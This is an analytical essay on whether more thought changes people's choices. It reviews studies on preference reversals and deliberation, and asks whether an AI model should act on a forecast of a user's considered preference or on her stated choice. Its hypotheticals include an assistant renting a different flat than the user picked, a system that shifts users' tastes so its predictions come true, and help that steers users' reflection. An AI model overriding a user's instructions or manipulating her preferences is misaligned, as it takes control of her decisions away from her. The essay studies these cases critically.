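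The researchers also never asked the women what they thought of the posters before they gave reasons, so they could not check whether anybody's original attitude came back, which is the most important step in Wilson's explanation. They inferred it from the control group's preferences, and wrote that this part of the explanation needed more direct evidence.

This was one experiment on 43 students from one university, using free posters that the researchers had selected because most people preferred two of them. A study this small could easily have overestimated the effect, and the difference might have disappeared if a few of the women had been in a better mood when they were phoned. The experiment appears to have no published direct replication. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, returned to the choice of college courses with a modified procedure, but they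 asked students which courses they intended to take. *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering* also reports an experiment with posters, but it compared deliberate choosers with people who let their minds wander.

### The claim that distraction beats deliberation

In the 2000s the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further than Wilson, who had warned against one way of thinking about some choices. Dijksterhuis argued that people should leave complex choices in general to unconscious thought, meaning thought that continues while their attention is elsewhere. In his theory, conscious thought is more precise but can handle only a few pieces of information at once, while unconscious thought can combine far more. It followed that people should think carefully about a simple purchase, such as oven gloves, but that before choosing a house they should read the information and then do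 something unrelated, such as a crossword.

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006), in *On Making the Right Choice*, tested this with four imaginary cars, one of which had more good features than the others. Participants read either 4 or 12 facts about each car, then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams. With 12 facts per car, about 60 per cent of the distracted participants chose the best car, against about 25 per cent of those who had deliberated, which is no better than guessing among four cars. Each group had around 20 people.

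Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2009), in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making*, point out that the experiment had no group who chose immediately, so nobody can tell whether distraction improved choices or four minutes of thinking made them worse. The thinkers also had to work from memory, whereas people buying a car can usually look at the facts again. The researchers defined the best car as the one with the most good features, so a cupholder could matter as much as fuel economy. The MIT Press Reader describes later studies that asked people how important each feature was to them. Most people chose the option that their own answers favoured, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or chosen at once.

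Dijksterhuis and colleagues also asked 54 shoppers about their purchases a few weeks later. Among shoppers at a department store that sold mostly simple products, those who had thought more before buying were more satisfied. Among IKEA shoppers, who mostly bought furniture, those who had thought more were less satisfied. But nobody assigned these shoppers to think more or less, and some may have thought longer about a sofa because none of the sofas was quite right.

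Dijksterhuis and van Olden's *On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (2006) provides a better test of later satisfaction, again using posters. People who chose after a period of distraction were later more satisfied than people who had deliberated. This experiment did include a group who chose at once, and according to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014), they were no more satisfied than the people who had deliberated. That result matters more for the teacher than the benefit of distraction does, because if deliberating led people away from what suited them, those who followed their first impression should have been happier.

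Other researchers struggled to repeat the basic result about cars. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, ran a version with 98 Australian students and found the opposite pattern. Those who deliberated rated the best car 2.6 points above the worst on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for those who did a word puzzle, although the scores varied too much for a firm conclusion. He then combined 17 experiments with 888 participants. The average effect favoured distraction by a quarter of a standard deviation, but the margin of error included zero, and the five experiments with significant results had the largest effects and the smallest samples. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* (2009) reported further failures to replicate the effect.

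Supporters of the theory answered that distraction helps only under certain conditions, such as a suitable puzzle and enough time. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that met all the conditions supporters had listed (*On making the right choice*, 2015). Each of 399 students made one choice after deliberating and another after a three-minute word search. They picked the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 per cent after the word search, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average and did about as well as those who had to deliberate for three minutes.

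The same researchers collected 61 published comparisons, including their own. Only 16 were significant, 12 in favour of distraction and 4 in favour of deliberation. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations. But the small studies leaned toward distraction, possibly because researchers were less likely to publish small studies that found nothing. When Nieuwenstein and colleagues corrected for this, the advantage fell to almost nothing (0.02).

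Studies of medical decisions found a similar result. In *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015) combined the four studies in which doctors or students judged cases after thinking or after a distraction, and found no overall benefit from distraction. Dijksterhuis had suggested that distraction would help experts most. In these studies, experts did slightly worse after a distraction and novices slightly better, but neither effect was clearly different from zero.

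Dijksterhuis disputed the conclusion. He told Scientific American, for *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All*, that psychologists had analysed some earlier data poorly, but that the 2015 review would have come out differently had it included every experiment. This is not a strong reply, because only one of the excluded experiments had claimed an advantage for distraction, and a different selection of older studies would not change what the 399 students did. His finding that distracted choosers were later happier with their posters has not been refuted, but it remains poorly tested. Acker deliberately excluded studies of later satisfaction, because being content with something weeks later is not the same as picking the option with the most good features. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also measured only whether people picked the best option.

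### Verbal analysis and time

The failure of the distraction experiments removes the main support for the broader claim that people choose worse when they think longer about a complex choice. Acker also compared deliberating with choosing immediately in 13 datasets, and the two groups did about equally well. The failure doesn't refute Wilson's findings, because his participants wrote out reasons for liking things they could take home, whereas those in the distraction experiments thought silently about imaginary cars and flats.

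Time can't easily explain the poster results either, because both groups sat in front of the same posters and filled in a questionnaire before choosing. Only the subject of their writing differed. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which focusing on feelings, without trying to explain them, did not disrupt people's attitudes the way giving reasons did. In another of their studies, people who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

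Similarly, *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which deliberation made people's preferences less consistent. This fits Wilson's idea that analysis produces unstable attitudes, but it would also fit a simpler account in which thinking weakens people's attachment to what they would have chosen first.

In *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020) propose that some responses come to mind faster than others, through habit or emotion, and that people act on them if they answer quickly. On their account, the pull of the first response fades if people wait, and a slower one can become stronger. The researchers cite experiments with three- and four-year-olds who tended to give a tempting wrong answer. A delay of a few seconds reduced the children's errors, even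 when a distracting task kept them from thinking about the answer during the delay.

In studies by Martiny-Huenger and colleagues, adults chose between a safe sum and a gamble. The researchers described the options sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. People usually take more risks when they face a loss, but participants who had adopted the plan "If I make a decision, then I will think carefully" showed less of this tendency than those who planned to respond spontaneously. The researchers conclude that a shift from option A to option B after deliberation is not in itself evidence that B is the more rational choice, since B may have been the only alternative on offer. By the same logic, the shift is not in itself evidence that B suits people less.

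The poster experiment can't fully separate this account from Wilson's, because the art posters were both the favourites and the harder ones to praise in words. A version in which the favourite's merits were easy to name would separate them. Giving reasons should then strengthen people's preference for the favourite if Wilson's explanation is right, but still weaken it if this account is right. Delay alone is the least likely explanation, since the control group also waited and almost all of them still took an art poster.

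The same exercise can help when a question has a right answer. In Isler and Yilmaz's test, people scored slightly higher on reasoning puzzles when they justified their answers in writing. The case for caution is strongest in matters of taste, where people struggle to put what they like into words. The teacher therefore has reason to be careful about writing a paragraph on why she likes the light in the bright flat, but no reason to sign on the Saturday. She could use the week to work out the commute, then go back and sit in both living rooms for an hour.

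## The case that there is no settled preference for reflection to find

Wilson's explanation assumes that the teacher has usual weights for light and commuting time, which return once she stops analysing. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein doubt that people always have such weights. They argue that people often have no preference between two complicated options until someone asks, and then work one out in a way that depends on the question. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. If the teacher's preference between the flats is constructed, she had no earlier preference for a week of thought to uncover.

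Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third view, that people form their preferences in the process of choosing, at least for important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments.

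### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of their experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. One bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. On average the two bets pay the same:

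$$\tfrac{11}{12}(12)-\tfrac{1}{12}(24)=9, \qquad \tfrac{2}{12}(79)-\tfrac{10}{12}(5)=9.$$

Players chose the two bets about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88 per cent of the time they put the higher price on the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent did this. Their choices implied that they preferred the safer bet, but their prices implied that they preferred the long shot, a pattern known as a preference reversal. Carelessness doesn't explain it, because careless players should reverse in both directions, and the figures imply that only about one in nine of those who chose the long shot failed to price it higher.

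Slovic attributes the reversals to people using different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, usually by too little. When they choose, they pay more attention to the odds. The prize is especially prominent in pricing because it and the price are both sums of money. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

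Reversals also occur without gambling. In another experiment, people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time, but 75 per cent of the time they asked for more cash to give up the later payment than the earlier one.

People can approve of two answers that conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a student who had three times chosen a nearly certain 400 points over a less likely 1,600. Each time he had bid 400 for the safer bet, but he had bid 500, 650 and then 550 for the riskier one. Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, and he said "Yeah". But if he valued the bets at his last bids, she could have sold him the riskier one for 550 points, swapped it for the safer one he preferred, and bought that back for 400. He would have agreed to every step and lost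 150 points, with no bet left. We therefore can't infer from his approval which bet he preferred. In experiments on choice blindness, people even defend choices they never made.

### The order in which reasons come to mind

Choosing and pricing are different tasks, but even careful thought about a single question may not lead to one answer. *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) gives a reason to think so. According to its query theory, people break a decision into smaller questions and ask themselves these one at a time. They start by looking for reasons to keep whatever they will get if they do nothing. Recalling those reasons makes the opposing ones harder to recall, and the resulting balance of reasons influences their choice.

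In the first experiment, 176 volunteers considered online gift certificates. Half could have $50 that day or wait three months for a larger amount. The others could have $75 in three months or take a smaller amount that day. One participant would actually receive a certificate. The researchers found the amount today, $x_1$, that each person considered as good as a larger amount, $x_2$, in three months. They converted this into a yearly discount factor:

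$$\delta = \left(\frac{x_1}{x_2}\right)^{4}.$$

Someone who finds $60 today as good as $75 in three months has a three-month discount factor of 60/75, or 0.8. A year has four three-month periods, so the annual factor is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 0.41. A lower factor means less patience.

People deciding whether to wait averaged 0.34, and people deciding whether to speed things up averaged 0.57. Both groups had listed their thoughts before choosing. Those deciding whether to wait listed more thoughts in favour of taking the money now (39 per cent, against 28 per cent in the other group) and tended to list them earlier.

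The lists alone don't show that the order of thoughts affected the choice, because people may have listed reasons for what they already wanted. So Weber and colleagues set the order themselves in a second experiment with 112 people. Some participants gave their reasons in the order people in their position normally follow, and others in the opposite order. The table shows the average discount factors and how much $100 in three months would be worth today under each.

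| Order of reasons | Deciding whether to wait | Deciding whether to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.28 ($73) | 0.63 ($89) |
| Reversed | 0.41 ($80) | 0.48 ($83) |

Reversing the order cut the gap from 0.35 to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers don't report a direct test of the reduction, but their figures suggest it was larger than chance would easily produce. *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses* (2011) extended the work to losses, where the order in which people considered the options also mattered.

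The groups listed about the same number of thoughts, so there is no sign that one was more thorough. It seems that two people can deliberate equally carefully about the same options and reach different conclusions because they started from different ones. Suppose the letting agent has provisionally put the teacher's name on the bright flat. The teacher will probably think first of reasons to keep it, and may then find it harder to think of reasons for the quiet one. If her name were on the quiet flat, she might list just as many reasons and choose that flat instead.

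The figures from the reversed order may not show people's real level of patience, even though the two groups nearly agreed. Weber and colleagues suggest that participants may also have been silently asking themselves the questions in the usual order, which would have worked against the instructions. The two influences could have roughly cancelled out, bringing the groups close together without making their figures accurate.

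The participants thought for minutes. The effect might shrink over a week, because the teacher could go through her reasons many times, starting from a different flat each time. But she might instead keep repeating the reasons she thought of first.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) found that asking people to reason more carefully can strengthen such influences. He studied the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In one of his examples, a $1.90 beer has a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer is rated 75. Adding a $3.10 beer that is also rated 75 gives nobody a better option, but it gives people an extra reason to choose the $2.80 beer, because that beer is clearly better than the $3.10 one.

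Simonson told some of his 372 students that their choices would be confidential, and the others that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. When choices were confidential, 67 per cent took the $2.80 beer if an inferior option made it look good, and 57 per cent took it if the inferior option made the cheaper beer look good. Among students who might have to justify their choices, the figures were 87 and 53 per cent. Across two beers and two cars, the inferior option's effect was about 17 percentage points larger on average for students who might have to justify themselves. These students also took longer over the questionnaire (25.7 minutes against 23.0).

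The result was less clear for the compromise effect, in which an option gains support because it is in the middle of the range. Expecting to justify a choice strengthened this effect in a pilot study of 147 students but made little difference in the main study.

Simonson also asked a small group of graduate students to think aloud. One student had rated the importance of distance in choosing a supermarket as 10 out of 10, and variety as only 4. The student first chose the nearest of three shops, then noticed that the second nearest was both better stocked and half a mile closer than the farthest, and switched to it. More thought led the student away from the shop that best fitted the ratings, because of a comparison with a shop the student had no reason to visit.

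Still, the students in the main study were making imaginary choices, and concern about what classmates would think may have influenced them more than any extra reasoning. Simonson also cites earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who had to answer for their judgements were less overconfident and relied less on first impressions. Having to justify a choice can therefore reduce some biases while strengthening others. If the teacher has to explain her choice to a colleague, she may check the commute more carefully and also prefer whichever flat is easier to defend.

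### Is there a rational person underneath?

Many economists who accept these findings still think people have real preferences beneath their mistakes. They try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and use that as the measure of what is good for her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they criticise it for treating a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Unlike ideal-advisor theories, which only imagine a better-informed version of the person, purification assumes that the right preference is already inside her.

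The main example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is an imagined version of Joe who has the same tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But this knowledge may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If it doesn't, he makes no mistake in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and Joe's choice could still depend on the display after all his errors were removed.

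The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, it seems safe to say that he would really rather have the fruit. *'On the Econ within'* answers that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror, but if he had gone to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which setting best represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

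This is a problem for anyone who uses endorsement to choose between a first choice and a considered one. If the teacher approves of the quiet flat on a tired Sunday evening and misses the bright one on a sunny morning, somebody has to decide which judgement counts. Regret that persists across many settings is stronger evidence than regret reported only once.

### How much is settled after all

Some choices are clearly mistakes on any view. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, since we can rank the tariffs by price without knowing her tastes. Lonnie's choice of milk is a similar mistake if all he wants is to feel better. Construction is a more plausible explanation when a person must give up some of one good thing for another and has never decided how much of one is worth how much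 of the other.

Many preferences also seem stable. Experiments with bets designed to produce reversals typically find them in 40 to 50 per cent of cases, so people's answers agree at least half the time. The casino bets were equally good on average, and a person may lose little by getting either one. It would be odd to conclude from such bets that the teacher has no settled preference between a dry flat and a damp one at the same rent.

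However, the effect isn't limited to near ties. In a study that Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life to the cheaper one that saved fewer. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

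Defenders of settled preferences can point out that reversals shrink with experience. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that reversals had no relevance to economics, but the reversals persisted when they offered stronger incentives and controlled for other explanations. Later researchers eliminated them in experimental markets where people made repeated decisions, received feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. These people may have discovered what they really preferred, or they may only have learned to make their answers consistent. To tell the difference, researchers could train several similar groups separately and see whether they arrived at the same preferences. In any case, the teacher will rent only a few flats in her life, and she won't promptly lose money if her choices are inconsistent.

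People may also remove an inconsistency when they see both questions together. The statistician Leonard Savage did this with two imaginary choices between gambles. In the first, he preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to an 89 per cent chance of the same sum, a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. These preferences violated an axiom of his own theory. He rewrote the gambles as prizes on 100 lottery tickets and saw that the options in each choice differed on only 11 tickets. He asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for 10 chances in 11 of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he changed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error.

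Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage changing his second choice, but they deny that he had to change that one. The axiom required only that the two choices match, so he could equally well have changed the first. He settled the conflict by asking himself a third question and trusting that answer more than the other two. Someone who felt surer about one of the original choices could have relied on that choice instead.

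A defender could drop the idea of an inner agent and look for the smallest change that would make a person's preferences consistent. But the casino player could become consistent by changing either her choice or her prices, and consistency alone favours neither. The critique is therefore convincing against the claim that removing errors always leaves a single preference, though it doesn't show that removing them never does.

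### A forecast has to include the way of reflecting

An assistant that asks what the teacher would want after a week's thought can therefore be asking an incomplete question. The answer may depend on whether she compares the flats directly or decides what rent she would pay for each, which one she considers first, and whether she expects to explain her choice to anyone. A designer who has to specify these details partly chooses the flat for her, even if every detail is reasonable and the assistant predicts her response perfectly.

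The same is true of an assistant that only gives advice. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who explain treatments and leave the decision to the patient. If patients form their preferences during that conversation, the doctor helps create the preference he or she means to respect. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. Slovic adds that working out a strong rationale might protect the patient from regret. That would benefit the patient, but low regret would then be weaker evidence that the treatment suited the patient better than the alternative.

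None of this favours the first choice, because if the considered choice is constructed, the first may be too. The teacher's wish to sign on the Saturday may have depended on which flat she saw first, or on whether the sun was out.

An assistant could adapt a rule that Infante and colleagues attribute to the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which is to respect the preferences that stay the same when irrelevant conditions change and accept that the rest are ambiguous. The assistant would predict the teacher's choice under several reasonable ways of reflecting, such as starting with each flat in turn. If she took the quiet flat in nearly all of them, she would have a settled preference to forecast. If the predictions split evenly, making them more accurate would not show which flat she prefers, because her choice would depend on how she thinks about it.

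## The case for helping people think and leaving the choice with them

The teacher's choice may depend partly on how she thinks about it. According to a fourth view, she should decide for herself how to do that. Her assistant may tell her about the noise, suggest that she ask the letting agent for a few days to decide, or ask what she would miss about the light. It should then sign for the flat she picks, even if it predicts that another week would change her mind.

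People give three separate reasons for helping someone think and leaving the choice with her. The choice may have value because she made it, a forecast of what she would choose after reflection may be wrong, and she can't check a forecast that someone else makes for her. Perfect forecasts would resolve only the second concern.

### A choice has value because the person made it

For some choices, an assistant can recommend an option with little risk. In an easy choice, a person can in principle rank the options by how much she expects to value them. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) accepts the use of AI to predict that ranking. Someone who takes a streaming service's top suggestion loses little, because searching through thousands of films for a slightly better one would take the whole evening.

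Becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher can be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for physicians should settle the choice, and often it wouldn't. Chang thinks a person can settle it by committing to one option, which creates a reason they didn't have before. They might, for example, decide to become someone who takes responsibility for other people's health. Until they commit, they have no preference between the careers for an assistant to predict.

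Villiger thinks AI can still help someone choosing a career to commit. A conversation may prompt her to find a reason of her own, or she may recognise one in the text the AI produces and adopt it. But if she only asks which career to take and goes along with the answer, she hasn't committed for any reason. An assistant that learns from behaviour may also fail to notice that the choice was hers to settle, because someone who commits to tennis over football will pick tennis again next time, just as she would if she had always preferred it.

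This argument covers only options that are on a par, and the teacher's two flats may not be. A broader argument is that people tend to value outcomes more, and regret them less, when they feel that the decision was theirs, as Nagaraj (2025) points out in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*. However, an assistant could forecast this effect too. If choosing for herself would make the teacher happier with either flat, a good forecast of her happiness would be a reason to leave the choice with her. The claim that she is entitled to choose her own home even if she would be no happier for it needs a moral argument, which studies of satisfaction can't provide.

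### A forecast of reflection may be wrong

Forecasts are hardest when a choice would lead to an experience unlike any the person has had. Becoming a parent is the standard example, because people can't know beforehand what it will be like, and it may change what they care about. Bioethicists have proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor" for patients who can't decide for themselves. It would combine data on similar patients with the patient's own emails and social media posts. Some have suggested that it could also advise patients who can decide but are unsure.

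Villiger doubts that such a system could predict how much someone would value parenthood. The person's data may show that she watches a lot of baby videos, but this can't predict how she would feel about having children without a generalisation about how people who watch such videos feel about it. The system would therefore rely either on how much other people valued parenthood or on how she values other things.

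This doesn't show that the forecast would be inaccurate, since every forecast, including the teacher's own guess about how she would cope with noise, generalises from something. Villiger also makes a stronger point, that even an accurate forecast of how parenthood would change someone's values does not settle how to weigh her present values against her later ones.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same gap in preference matching, the aim of making an AI system act as its user prefers. They accept this aim for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how much extra they would pay for quality. But an assistant that helps someone for years has to deal with changing preferences. If they change because she learns something, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. That doesn't help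 when she takes up an art form to develop a taste for it, or when her tastes simply drift. Her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones, so the assistant has no obvious reason to favour them. An assistant that tries only to satisfy her current preferences might end up manipulating them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train assistants to meet a standard of good assistance that society agrees on. They suggest a good assistant should not assume that a preference from one context holds in another. When options seem incomparable, it should help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. But they also think a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. If the teacher has said for years that nothing matters more to her than sleep, a good assistant would surely mention this before signing for the bright flat.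 It is less clear what it should do if she then repeats the instruction.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, examines this kind of disagreement by imagining an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become. A lapsed vegetarian asks it whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered her. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a strict vegetarian, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. The adviser may have been wrong about her from the start, or she may have changed. She may also still hold the value and be making an excuse because it has become inconvenient.

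Lang calls the difficulty of telling these apart the anchoring problem. An adviser that always sticks to the user's original values will miss real changes, while one that always accepts her latest statement will indulge her excuses. He thinks the adviser and the user should reason it through together. The adviser can ask whether she never held the value or no longer holds it, and how she felt when reminded of it. If she feels that she has betrayed herself, that is some evidence that she still holds it. A sudden, large and unexplained change needs more justification than a small one. If her answers don't settle the matter, the adviser should leave its models as they are until it learns more.

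Under Lang's method, the adviser can refuse to update its models of the user, but it can't veto what she does. The teacher's assistant could likewise keep predicting that the quiet flat would suit her, tell her so, and still sign for the bright one. A drawback of the method is that it makes people justify their changes of mind. Wilson's poster experiment suggests that explaining a taste can temporarily alter it, so asking for justifications might cause some of the changes the method is meant to examine.

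### The person cannot check the forecast

Suppose an assistant rents a quiet flat for a woman on Saturday because it predicts that she would choose it after thinking for a week. She never gets that week, so nobody finds out what she would have chosen. If she is content a year later, that wouldn't show the prediction was right, since she might have been just as content in the other flat. If the assistant had told her that the bar below the other flat closes at two, she could have gone there at night to hear how loud it was.

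Villiger also cites the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who points out that a system can predict preferences more accurately by changing them to fit its predictions. In Villiger's own example, a film service can learn what viewers like, or it can keep showing them one type of film until they like it. Its predictions would be equally accurate either way, and a viewer whose taste had changed might feel that the service understood her perfectly.

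The assistant could partly solve this by recording its forecast without revealing it, letting her deliberate, and then comparing the forecast with her choice. After a few dozen choices of restaurants and train tickets, she would know how often it was right. But she will choose only a few homes in her life. If she trusted the assistant with a lease because of its record on restaurants, she would be assuming that its skill carries over from one to the other, much like the extrapolation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against.

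### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by Askell and colleagues, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This also requires Claude to make a forecast, but about whether the teacher would approve of relying on it rather than which flat she would pick after a week. Someone who is trying to learn to judge flats for herself might later regret having asked Claude about every viewing, while someone who only needs a place to live might not. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it.

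OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 and organised it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what users intend and prefer. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

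These aims can conflict, because the more an assistant remembers about the teacher, the better its grounds for thinking her latest instruction is a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An instruction that contradicts everything a user has said for a year could easily be one of those cases.

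### Do outsiders restrict a considered choice less?

If people thought that considered choices deserved special respect, they should interfere less with a decision when the person has had time to think. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested this with 2,702 Americans who set rules for someone else's gamble. The player sees 25 boxes and decides how many to open. Each is worth $20, but one of them, chosen at random, wipes out all the winnings if the player opens it. Someone who opens $k$ boxes therefore wins on average

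$$20k\left(1-\frac{k}{25}\right) \text{ dollars},$$

which is highest at 12 or 13 boxes, at about $125.

Each participant could cap the number of boxes the player was allowed to open. Grossmann randomly varied whether the player had to decide at once, had to wait a day after learning the rules, or could decide at once and revise the decision a day later.

| When the player decides | Average cap | Boxes participants expected the average player to open |
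|---|---|---|
| At once | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| After a day | 17.7 | 11.1 |
| At once, with a chance to revise | 17.3 | 10.9 |

Participants expected players to take less risk after a day's thought, which would bring the average player closer to the 9.6 boxes that participants on average thought ideal. Yet they set almost the same cap for players who decided after a day as for players who decided at once. Each group had more than 600 people, enough to rule out a difference of about a box and a half between the two caps.

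Another group could impose the day's wait, set a cap, or do both. About 39 per cent imposed the wait, and they set caps just as tight as those who didn't. Of the whole group, 78 per cent restricted the player in some way, compared with 68 per cent of those who could only set a cap for a player deciding at once. Offering the gentler rule therefore added restrictions without replacing any.

Three-quarters of participants still set a cap above the number of boxes they thought ideal. This left the player room to disagree with them, which suggests they had some respect for her choice. They left about as much room for a first choice as for a considered one. That fits the idea that a choice deserves respect because it is the person's own, however long she thought about it.

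But the caps may have been meant for reckless players. A cap of 17 doesn't stop anyone from maximising their average winnings, and participants may have thought that a day would calm moderate players without changing the most extreme ones. Grossmann favours this explanation, but he asked only about the average player, so he can't confirm it. He also mentions an earlier experiment of his in which people intervened less when the person choosing knew more about the options. Outsiders may care more about whether someone is informed than about how long they have had to decide, since a player can spend the day without thinking about the boxes.

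The gamble also called for calm arithmetic, and each participant knew that their rule might never apply to a real player. People might respond differently to a day's reflection before a gun purchase, where they may worry more about impulsive decisions.

### People without time, and help that steers

Extra time and questions do little for someone who can't use them. A tenant who has to answer the agent by five o'clock, with two tired children in the car, can't stop to examine her values with an adviser. Villiger limits his argument to rational agents using unbiased AI, and Lang leaves to later work the case of people with little self-insight or capacity for long discussion. An assistant that always leaves the choice to its user might therefore serve calm and articulate people best.

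No help is neutral, either. Nagaraj notes that a system's design can steer people's reflection toward whatever the system treats as important, and his simulation illustrates how easily this happens. He had two AI agents choose between a practical car and a luxury one, after making one of them prone to choosing the luxury car against its own stated values. General advice about practicality did not correct this agent, but a prompt to reflect and choose again did. However, the prompt appeared only when an agent picked the luxury car. An assistant that asks the teacher "are you sure?" only when she picks the bright flat is likewise steering her toward the quiet one.

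Lang accepts that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and asks which kinds of influence leave people able to decide for themselves. He would have the adviser default to factual claims in the least biasing wording available, and let users ask for something more forceful. Nagaraj suggests showing users opposing arguments and how uncertain the system is. The assistant could also ask the same questions whichever flat the teacher picked. These measures don't make its help neutral, but she can still reject its suggestions. An assistant that signs a different lease based on a forecast also steers her, and she may not find out until it is too late to object.

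The hurried tenant can delegate the choice and still control it. She might tell her assistant to take whichever flat is quieter, as long as the rent is below a certain figure and she can cancel within a fortnight. The assistant might also ask the letting agent to hold both flats until Monday, to give her more time. But she may delegate as hastily as she would have chosen, and the agent may refuse to wait. An assistant that follows her first choice will then sometimes get her the worse flat, and anyone who holds this view has to accept that loss. How often it would happen depends on how often more thought would have improved her choice.

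## Whether more time, information or discussion changes what people choose

How often more thought changes a choice depends on what people are choosing and what they do with the extra time. In one experiment, waiting an hour before a decision about work changed about a quarter of choices, while ten extra seconds before a decision about sharing money made almost no difference on average.

### An hour's wait before dividing up work

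The best evidence that thinking itself changes choices comes from the waiting-period experiments by Imas and colleagues. In the first, 122 people recruited online had to complete a set of dull tasks. Each task took about a minute and involved counting the zeros in a large table of zeros and ones. Participants divided the tasks between two one-hour work periods and could spend the rest of the time as they liked.

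Putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them. When delay added the most work, a person could do 40 tasks in the first hour, 60 in the second, or a mixture. Doing all the tasks in the first hour left about 80 of the 120 minutes free, while putting them all off left about 60. The session was the same length either way, so nobody could go home early by working first.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in when they learned the terms, when they chose and when the work began. The last column shows the average over four sets of terms. The most anyone could do in the first period was 40.

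| Group | Learned the terms | Chose | Work began | Tasks in first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | At once | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | At the start | After an hour | After an hour | 35.4 |
| Delay only | After an hour | After an hour | After an hour | 29.1 |
| Advance choice | At the start | At the start | After an hour | 31.6 |

In the immediate group, 46 per cent of choices put all the work first. In the waiting-period group, 73 per cent did.

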